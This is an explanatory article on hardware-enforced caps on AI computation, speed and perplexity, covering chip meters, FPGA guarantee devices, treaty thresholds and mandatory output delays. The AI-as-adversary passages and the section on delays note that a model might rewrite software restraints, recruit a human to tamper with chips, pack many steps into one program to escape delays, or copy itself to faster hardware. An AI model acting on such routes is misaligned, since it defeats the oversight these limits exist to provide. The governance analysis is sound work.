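# Hardware-enforced limits on AI computation and speed: what on-chip and FPGA controls can and cannot guarantee

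## What is a hardware-enforced limit on AI?

A hardware-enforced limit on AI is a restriction that a machine's physical components impose on how much or how fast an AI system can compute. For example, a chip might stop after a set amount of work until its owner gets permission for more, or a device on a data centre's outgoing connection might hold back every answer for a minimum time. These limits are one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM). O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, use this term for anything that serves an AI policy goal through functions embedded in hardware, so it includes features that only report how someone uses a chip as well as features that restrict the use.

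Most of these limits exist only as designs or simulations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed mechanisms for readiness. The ones that governments and cloud companies could use today mostly monitor computation from outside or control who gets access to it. Mechanisms that securely count operations on the chip or switch it off from within still need research and development.

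### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. Computers usually store these numbers in floating-point form, a version of scientific notation with some digits and an exponent. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act has its own definition, "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (European Commission, *Article 3*).

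FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures speed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That figure is for 8-bit integer operations, which are not floating-point operations, so a meter that followed the legal definition literally would not count them. O'Gara and colleagues list integer arithmetic separately among the things a chip could meter, as a sign of high-speed matrix multiplication.

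Training a model means running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Petrie and Aarne give the example of the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second without pause for 54 days, together they would perform about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Real totals are lower because chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, and training sometimes stops. Meta's training was interrupted 466 times in a 54-day period.

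Running a trained model does not change its weights, and each answer takes far less computation than training. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole input together, so it can use each number it fetches from memory many times. During decode, it produces the output one token at a time and does little arithmetic with each number it fetches, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. A hardware limit can therefore slow one phase much more than the other. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) reports simulations of an older Nvidia chip in which slower access to the on-chip cache slowed decode badly but hardly affected prefill. Shrinking the cache slowed prefill much more than decode.

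Speed can mean latency, which is how long one result takes, or throughput, which is how many results come out per second. A service that works on 1,000 requests at a time and takes 10 seconds for each has a latency of 10 seconds and a throughput of 100 answers per second. If the service then holds each finished answer for another 50 seconds, latency rises to a minute, but throughput stays the same because it keeps processing new requests while finished answers wait. An AI agent that must wait for each answer before taking its next step loses 50 seconds per step, so a 200-step task takes nearly three hours longer.

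### Four quantities to limit

A compute cap limits the total number of operations used to train or run a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a finite FLOP budget, with a shutdown or severe slowdown once the chip has used it up. The chip's circuits or its firmware, the low-level code stored on the device, would keep the count. Because ten thousand chips can each stay within budget and still train a model that together takes them far above the intended total, a separate processor or an outside authority has to add up the counts.

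A rate cap limits operations or tokens per second. It can be built into the circuits that feed data to the arithmetic units, as in Ma and Forzani's design, or into the firmware that sets the clock speed. A separate device could limit how fast tokens leave the system. A building's limited power supply can also impose a crude rate cap, since every operation uses energy. A rate cap alone does not limit the total number of operations, because a developer held to half the speed can run the computation for twice as long.

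The third candidate is communication between chips, which large training runs depend on. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. O'Gara and colleagues describe a proposal that lets a pod (a group of accelerators joined by very fast links) run at full speed internally but severely restricts traffic to anything outside it. Such a limit could sit in the chip's own links, in the network card that connects a server to other servers, or in the switches between them. It can also be built into the data centre's wiring by leaving out a cable.

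The last quantity is time. A mandatory delay is a minimum wait before an output, or an agent's next step, gets through. The natural place to enforce it is at the exit, in a network card, in a separate device on the only path out, or at the building's outside connection. In principle, a chip's firmware or circuits could hold the result too. Ma and Forzani also add delays, but theirs act on memory accesses inside the chip and slow the computation itself, whereas a mandatory delay only holds the finished result.

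Laws already use three of these quantities, though to trigger extra duties rather than to set limits. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ total operations used in training, as Ansari recounts. A 2023 US executive order, in force until January 2025, required cloud providers to report on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. Both relied on companies to report their own figures.

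### Why use hardware?

Software can impose all of these limits, and it is cheaper and easier to change than hardware. Cloud companies routinely cap their customers' use. But whoever controls a machine controls its software, so an administrator can remove a cap as easily as install one. Ma and Forzani apply the same concern to AI agents. An agent with permission to run commands and edit files on its host runs in the same software environment as the rules meant to restrain it, so it might rewrite them. The argument for hardware is that it can place the limit below any level the restrained party can reach.

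The delay after wrong passcodes on a locked iPhone is enforced by hardware. According to *Passcodes and passwords*, a page of Apple's security documentation, a fourth wrong passcode brings a wait of one minute, a seventh brings an hour and a ninth brings eight hours. After the tenth, the owner has to connect the phone to a computer. The Secure Enclave, a security processor separate from the one that runs the apps, enforces these waits instead of the phone's ordinary software, and restarting the phone only starts the current wait again. The parts that make this possible have counterparts in AI chips.

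The first of these parts is control over firmware. With secure boot, a device starts only with firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Many devices also block downgrades to older versions with known flaws. All these checks depend on a root of trust, the keys and circuits that the rest of the system has to trust without checking. Ansari notes that the manufacturer fuses these keys into the chip on the H100.

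A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It supports attestation, in which the device signs a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. A remote regulator could use that statement to check a developer's account of a training run, but not to prevent a different run. Petrie and Aarne point out that a TEE makes records harder to falsify but leaves developers free to run other software without safeguards.

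Prevention requires something like a usage licence, a signed message that allows a chip a set amount of further work. In the firmware design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), the chip checks for a valid, unused licence when it starts, adds the licence's allowance to a meter, and counts the meter down with each clock tick. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs another licence.

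Apple also ties each passcode to a secret identifier in the individual phone, so a thief cannot copy the data to a faster machine and guess there. Each guess has to happen on the phone and takes about 80 milliseconds, so trying all six-character combinations of lowercase letters and digits would take more than five and a half years. A trained AI model is a file of weights that is not tied to any chip. Without further protection, anyone who copies the file to a chip with no limit escapes the limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the weights before they leave a controlled device, possibly so that only other approved devices can decrypt them.

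### Where a limit can sit

The most secure place for a limit is in the chip's own circuits, because an attacker would have to alter microscopic structures to reach it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes an extreme version, which spreads thousands of redundant security blocks through the accelerator so that disabling a few has no effect. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would need roughly another three to four years to drop out of frontier AI development. They put the total at 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work.

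Firmware is much quicker to deploy, because an update can reach chips already in data centres. It usually needs the manufacturer's cooperation, since only the manufacturer can sign the update, and the limit is still exposed to any physical weaknesses in those chips.

Network cards are another attractive place for a limit because data passing between servers has to go through them, and some operators already replace the standard card with their own. A limit there can act on a whole distributed workload, but not directly on work that stays inside one server.

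Enforcing limits with a separate device avoids redesigning the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues propose a design called FlexHEG, which would put a "guarantee processor" beside the accelerator to check that it is used according to agreed rules. A secure enclosure would surround both.

Such a device might be a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA. An ordinary chip's circuits are fixed at the factory, but an FPGA is a grid of general-purpose logic blocks with adjustable wiring, and a configuration file called a bitstream turns the grid into a particular circuit. Loading a different bitstream changes the circuit. Petrie and Aarne see advantages in using an FPGA when parties who distrust each other must all accept the device: outsiders can audit the configuration, and the chip's regular structure may make physical sabotage easier to spot. But anyone who can load an unauthorised bitstream can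 remove the limit, so the bitstream needs the same protection by signatures as firmware does.

Petrie and Aarne mention an entire data centre as the extreme case of a secure enclosure. Large enclosures need less tailoring to each accelerator, so they could be ready sooner. But a larger surface has more room for flaws, and an intruder who defeats one enclosure reaches every chip inside.

### Whom must the limit bind?

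Makers of secure hardware mostly aim to protect a device's owner from outsiders. Apple's delays, for example, protect a phone's owner from a thief. Limits on AI often reverse this arrangement, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, because the person to guard against may own the machine, work beside it every day and be able to take it apart. A limit might have to bind any of three very different parties.

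One possible adversary is the chip's owner, typically a company subject to domestic law. A company might cheat if it expected to get away with it, but it has a lot to lose if caught, and its employees could reveal the cheating. Petrie and Aarne draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass tests. A tamper-evident casing, which shows an inspector that someone has opened it, may be enough against such an owner.

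A hostile state is harder to defend against. It can put hundreds of specialists to work in secret, and it may have helped design the device meant to restrain it. It may also abandon a treaty openly, in which case it will not care whether inspectors find a broken seal. Petrie and Aarne therefore conclude that limits on future use need a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can get past the controls.

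The third party is the AI model itself, which Ma and Forzani say earlier governance proposals overlooked by concentrating on unauthorised humans. Ansari's ranking of adversaries, for instance, runs from commercial actors through non-state groups to nation-states and omits the model. A model may be able to rewrite any software on its host, but it cannot physically tamper with the chip by itself. Ma and Forzani assume that no adversary, human or AI, can alter the chip's circuits. That is a modest assumption about a model acting alone, but it excludes most of the problem posed by a state with a semiconductor laboratory. It is also less secure if the model recruits a human helper, who could tamper with the chip on its behalf.

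What a hardware limit can guarantee depends on whom it is meant to constrain. Suppose a chip in a data centre is held to a maximum rate by a device in a sealed box beside it, which has no software controls, and inspectors visit every month. A model running on the chip may have no way to lift the cap. A company would have to break the seal and risk being caught. A government that had just expelled the inspectors could open the box with ordinary tools, and no inspector would be there to check the seal.

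## What caps on AI computation have been proposed, and would they hold back capability?

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two hard limits to rule out superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The first limits the total computation used for any AI output to 10²⁷ FLOP, counting both training the model and producing the output. The second limits the speed of any AI system to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Aguirre set the limit on total computation above what developers had used to train any model by then, so it would not have affected existing models.

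Developers would also have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to a regulator. They would begin with quarterly good-faith estimates of the computation used and eventually attach a cryptographically signed total to each output.

Dividing the total cap by the rate cap gives 10⁷ seconds, so a system running continuously at the permitted speed would reach the permitted total in about 116 days. The reporting thresholds have the same ratio. Aguirre estimates that roughly 1,000 H100s deliver 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, as do 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which he priced at about $5 million in total. The rate cap is a hundred times higher, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s running one AI system. Meta would have had to report its Llama 3 training run, but the run was far below both caps.

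Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out how governments might introduce limits on AI computation. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might pass 10²⁷ FLOP. Within about a year it would require chipmakers to build in controls. Chips in a fast-linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would then need regular permission from a remote "governor". The hardware would send the governor usage data along with requests for more computation. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chips, but the hardware could also require signatures from several parties. If each permission covers only a little work, the governor can switch a model off by withholding the next one. Later an international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the limits and could raise or lower them. Aguirre thinks existing chips have the hardware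 for a first version, but the scheme as a whole is still only a proposal.

### What counts towards the total

A chip can count its own operations but cannot determine where its input came from, and Aguirre's cap depends on that history. The cap counts the computation in a "compute causal graph", which contains every digital computation whose result, had it been different, could have changed the output. This includes preparing the data, training the model and running it. If part of the training data came from another AI model, the graph also includes that model's training, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input.

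This closes some loopholes. The total for a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model trained a little further, includes the original model's total plus the computation used for the extra training. The total for a distilled model, which is a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, includes the computation used to train both models. However, if a developer trains several models and people decide which to keep, the computation used to train the discarded ones does not count.

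The rules are harder to apply when AI systems do more of the work. The exemption for discarded models depends on human judgement, so it is unclear what happens if an AI system chooses which model to keep and a person only approves the choice. Long-running agents are also a problem, because each step depends on earlier ones and the total keeps growing. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and then ran continuously at the rate cap would reach the total cap after 104 days. If a person made a "significant change", part of the count would apparently restart, but Aguirre gives no test for what counts as significant. A meter on the chip would count the computation done there, but someone would still have to decide which model it counts toward.

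### Limits in treaties and laws

Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four name thresholds, and their outright bans start at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The one listed under Miotti caps total computation at the same level as Aguirre's, but its rate cap is ten times lower, and a system running at that rate would need more than three years to reach the total. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP and sets no speed limit.

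| Proposal or law | Ban above (FLOP) | Extra duties above (FLOP) | Limits on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, duties above 10¹⁸ |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, duties above 10¹⁷ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | More than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities |
| EU AI Act | none | 10²⁵ | – |
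| California's SB 53 | none | 10²⁶ | – |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest caps, in a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of a finished model would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. The 10²⁴ cap is well below current practice. By the estimates cited in the paper, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would have prohibited both. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows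 at what scale training becomes dangerous.

The proposal would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 16 chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a developer could cross the lower threshold on unmonitored hardware. Reaching the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years.

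A developer whose model passes the EU's threshold must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 also imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither law bans models for exceeding its threshold, so enforcing them doesn't require chips that can shut down.

### Are the caps above or below the models of 2026?

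Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These models used less than a tenth of Aguirre's total and fell below the threshold in SB 53. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation but has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

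Laboratories usually keep training figures secret, so the sizes of the largest models can only be guessed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) opened a discussion of the disclosure on LessWrong, where another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" leaves room for the biggest Claude models to have used more. He supposes about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model whose training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. If he is right, Aguirre's cap would permit every model Anthropic sells today but block that larger one.

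Nesov also specifies the number format for his figures, which the proposed caps don't do. He writes that 8-bit arithmetic runs 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit on Nvidia's Rubin chips, compared with about twice as fast on older chips. Under a FLOP/s cap that doesn't specify a format, the same Rubin chip would therefore count as 4.4 times as powerful whenever its owner switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

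### How quickly better algorithms undo a cap

A cap on computation holds back capability only if developers cannot get more out of each operation, and they keep finding ways to do so. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. Suppose efficiency grows by a factor *r* every year and a cap cuts computation by a factor *k*. Developers are back where they started after

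log *k* / log *r* years.

For *r*, Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, efficiency gains would offset a tenfold cut in computation in two and a half years and a hundredfold cut in five. Holding effective compute steady would mean lowering a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP to 4 × 10²⁶ after one year and to about 10²⁵ after five, which is the level at which Aguirre currently proposes to require reporting. He concedes in a footnote that if the same rate applied to the most capable systems, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

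Efficiency may well be improving faster for today's language models than it did for image recognition, an older and narrower task. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to algorithms and expects the pace to rise as AI does more of the research. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods alone brought a threefold gain in 2026. A threefold gain every year would undo a tenfold cut in computation in 25 months, and a sixfold yearly gain would undo it in 15. All these calculations assume that efficiency improves regardless of the cap. A cap that left researchers with fewer chips for experiments might slow them down, but Aguirre's cap exempts discarded trials, so it would slow them little.

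backslashN called the Anthropic disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that depend on monitoring large clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough for a dangerous model. Another commenter drew the narrower conclusion that secret projects are easier than treaty designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov thought it depended on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. Even with a threefold gain in efficiency, on his numbers, a model as good as Fable 5.0 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

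Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need nearly 12,000 of them, which would be hard to hide. But this margin shrinks every year as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency grows 2.5-fold annually, then in a little under six years 16 H100s could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2026 after one year of training. With sixfold growth, they could do so in three years. A compute treaty signed today would probably hold back capability for some years, but how many depends heavily on the rate of efficiency growth, which nobody has measured precisely for frontier models.

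### Fine-tuning, distillation and longer thinking

Developers can also get around a cap without any new discovery by starting from an existing model. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, for example, so a ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would not stop someone from fine-tuning it, even though its original training used four times that much. The draft treaty therefore needs its separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. But the 16 H100s that it lets anyone keep unmonitored could do that much computation in about ten weeks. Distilling a larger model into a small one is even harder to police through hardware, because the chips that train the small model register only the small model's operations. Aguirre's rule would count the larger model's training as well, but it can work only if someone keeps honest records of where the data came from.

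Early thresholds were aimed at pretraining, in which language models learn to predict large amounts of text. Developers have since moved much of their effort to other methods. After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks such as mathematics and coding and get rewards for success. Many now also work through a problem at length before they answer, which moves computation from training to use. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the path to better AI, just as companies were turning to these alternatives.

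The timing of recent progress fits his account. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its article *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credits reasoning models. But reinforcement learning also uses computation, so this is evidence against counting only pretraining computation more than against counting computation at all.

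A threshold on training computation doesn't cover the computation a model uses to produce answers. Aguirre's cap on total computation includes it, but would still let a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train use nine times that amount on a single chain of work. His rate cap would limit how quickly the model could do so, but whether slower AI would be safer is a separate question.

### Lowering the cap and buying time

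Advocates of caps know that caps will become less effective as algorithms improve. Aguirre expects his to become harder to maintain and perhaps less relevant, but argues that the plan would still provide "valuable time". The international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues also let governments change their thresholds after the treaty takes effect. They would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and use interviews and whistleblowers to check for it, because chips cannot detect new algorithmic ideas.

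Lowering the threshold works only if whoever sets it can act quickly enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil whose members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. At the image-recognition rate, algorithms would become 2.5 times as efficient in a year, and members could lower the threshold at the next meeting to compensate. Ordinary legislation is too slow to do this. By Aguirre's count, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, long enough for a 25-fold gain at the same rate.

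Lowering a cap also becomes more disruptive each time. Aguirre's cap counts all the computation behind an output, including the model's training, so if an agency lowered it below the training total of a model already on sale, running that model would become illegal. Businesses that depended on the model would presumably fight the change. The draft treaty avoids this by restricting only new training, but that leaves existing models available for people to build on. Lowering a limit on speed creates another problem, because the limit would cover ever smaller clusters and, as chips improve, perhaps single processors.

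The end of a cap could be followed by a burst of progress. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a different kind of cap, but the problem is common to both. Companies that may not use a better algorithm still have reason to look for one, so unused discoveries accumulate. Someone may steal them, or a company that breaks the limit may jump most of the way back to where it would have been. Larsen and colleagues do not think this makes a cap harmful, because the later rush would have to do more harm than the extra time did good, and governments might lift the limit gradually or never. They would still prefer to restrict algorithmic research as well. I agree, because the next discovery can change how much a fixed cap on operations alone slows progress.

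### Perplexity as a different yardstick

If efficiency gains undermine a compute cap, one remedy is to limit a quantity that already includes them. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested such a quantity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each token, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The average over a long text is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, whether the improvement comes from more chips or from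 cleverer training.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural. A member of METR, which evaluates AI models, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration came from efficiency (comment reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

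Comparing companies takes some care because each splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.4, the model that reads the word as one token scores 1.4 per token, while the model that reads it as two scores 0.7. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove the difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble such a text.

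Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, describes them.

Lorica's first objection, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), is that pretraining loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on the measure of overall capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Lorica notes that o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o and that much of its gain came from reinforcement learning.

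Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that. They might have more trouble if a company had a plausible reason for changing how it splits text into tokens, or for training a model to do something other than predict the next token.

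Kaplan's third objection is that if pretraining were capped, companies would put more into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, or practice tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

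Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough measure of how much progress a perplexity cap would leave untouched. When the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model stayed the same, the capability scores of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held everywhere, a perplexity cap would stretch a year's progress to nearly two. Ivanov doubts that it would, and a cap would push companies to work harder on the methods it didn't restrict. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build something smarter despite the cap. They still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could add to.

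Perplexity is also less suited to hardware enforcement than the number of operations, which a chip can count as it runs. Measuring perplexity requires running the model on an agreed text that its developer has kept out of the training data. Secure hardware could confirm that the test took place and report the score, but the developer or an inspector would still have to stop the training.

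## Would forcing AI to run slowly make it safer?

Caps on computation or perplexity are meant to keep developers from building a system that is too capable. Speed limits allow such a system but are meant to give people time to check what it does and stop it if necessary. The case for slowing an AI is fairly good when it acts on the outside world step by step and someone is watching. The case is much weaker when the danger lies in a single output, such as a weapon design, or when competitors don't slow their systems.

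### Why speed might be dangerous

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by AI Impacts, sets out a four-step argument: AI may make events move much faster; people need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response; events could become so fast that people have almost no part in them; and a future that nobody steers would probably be bad by human standards. It introduces the argument with the example of a car, which travels some distance before the driver's foot reaches the brake, so even perfect brakes can fail to prevent a crash.

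Suppose an AI agent takes one step every two seconds, and a person needs ten minutes to see an alert, work out what is happening and stop the agent. The agent would take 300 more steps in that time. Adding a 60-second delay to each step would reduce that to fewer than ten.

*The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, predicts that AI will be far faster than people. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and AI already writes prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any human. The comparison with neurons probably exaggerates the difference in speed, since a language model needs an enormous number of operations to produce each token.

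Aguirre made a related argument in a later essay, *Control Inversion*, summarised in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025). In his analogy, a chief executive runs at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The staff mean well, but they cannot wait that long for decisions, so they find ways to work around the boss.

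Fast systems might also cause harm by reacting to each other. In an email that the blog Marginal Revolution published in April 2023, Brian Slesinsky pointed out that a chatbot does nothing until its user replies, so the user can think for as long as they like. Users lose this advantage when agents run in a loop. If many agents reacted to each other in a marketplace, they might cause something like a "flash crash", a sudden collapse in prices. Slesinsky suggested a small tax on each request to a language model and a minimum reaction time for the companies that serve them. He thought such limits "won't make AI safe" but would reduce some risks.

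Keep the Future Human suggests that hardware could enforce a "speed limit" on a running model, possibly by restricting which chips can connect to each other.

### Trading speed for quality

Lester Leong proposed a more ambitious use of slowness in *Slowed ASI*, a post about artificial superintelligence. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction, in *Superintelligence*, between AI that surpasses people by thinking faster (speed), by thinking better (quality), and by having many agents work together (collective). Leong treats total intelligence as the product of the three, and suggests raising quality while lowering speed and the number of agents by at least as much. His example is a plant that takes 30 to 40 years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity. People could study such a mind's work as it emerged.

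Leong wanted to run the AI on something inherently slow, such as DNA or chemical reactions, so that it could not speed itself up. Nobody has built such a system. A commenter replied that slowing ordinary computers would be easier, and Leong agreed this was possible in theory and a good way to test the idea. But he doubted that even old computers would be slow enough, because calculators from the 1960s multiply faster than any person. The commenter also noted that an AI on a slow machine could write a version of itself for a fast one.

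The multiplication is only a rough analogy, since nobody has a common scale for the three quantities. But Leong did test how much slowness weakens an AI. In *AI alignment via slow substrates*, he had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model, play StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides act at the same time. He added delays to the model's response time of about six seconds and had it play ten games at each delay against the game's easiest built-in opponent. It won all ten with no added delay or six extra seconds, nine with 12, seven with 18, two with 25 and none with 31. Leong reports that its decisions remained sensible but came too late.

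He played only ten games at each setting, and the model had not been trained to play slowly. A model with that training might rely more on defences built in advance. The result also applies only to contests where the situation keeps changing while the AI waits, so a 31-second delay would not hinder an AI planning a theft for next month.

### Delays and rate caps have different effects

Consider a task of 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes two seconds. The agent finishes in 33 minutes. If a device holds the result of each step for 60 seconds, the task takes about 17 hours. In general, *n* dependent steps that take *t* seconds each, with a delay of *d* seconds, take

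*n* (*t* + *d*) seconds.

The delay makes this task 31 times slower. But the operator can run 31 tasks at once and finish as many per day as before, which mainly requires extra memory. A rate cap on the whole system prevents this, because all the tasks share the same allowance.

| Arrangement | Time for one task | Tasks finished per day | Steps to check per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, one task at a time | 33 minutes | 43 | 1,800 |
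| 60-second delay, one task at a time | 17 hours | 1.4 | 58 |
| 60-second delay, 31 tasks side by side | 17 hours | 43 | 1,800 |
| Whole system capped at 1/31 of its speed, one task at a time | 17 hours | 1.4 | 58 |

A delay therefore gives people longer to check each step but may not reduce the number of steps. With 31 tasks running, about 30 results are waiting at any moment. If each takes a minute to check, the company needs 30 people checking continuously.

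A rate cap can reduce this workload only if it is low. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹² operations to produce each token, so Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow 50 million tokens per second, enough for 500,000 copies writing 100 tokens per second each. His cap limits how many copies can work together much more than how fast each one runs. People read about four words per second, so a copy writing 100 tokens per second would have to slow down nearly twentyfold for one reader to keep up.

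An operator can also reduce the effect of a delay by grouping steps into fewer outputs. If an agent packs its 1,000 steps into ten outputs, the delays add up to only ten minutes. For example, it might write a program that performs hundreds of actions and send it out once. The program would run at full speed on a machine that isn't subject to the delay.

Delaying each step adds more time to longer tasks. Ma and Forzani cite METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since mid-2024, an 8- to 16-fold increase per year. If the number of steps grew as fast, the equivalent of the 17-hour task a year later would take AI 6 to 11 days with the delay and 4 to 9 hours without it. METR measures length by how long the task takes a person, so the number of steps may grow more slowly.

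### Speed bumps on stock exchanges

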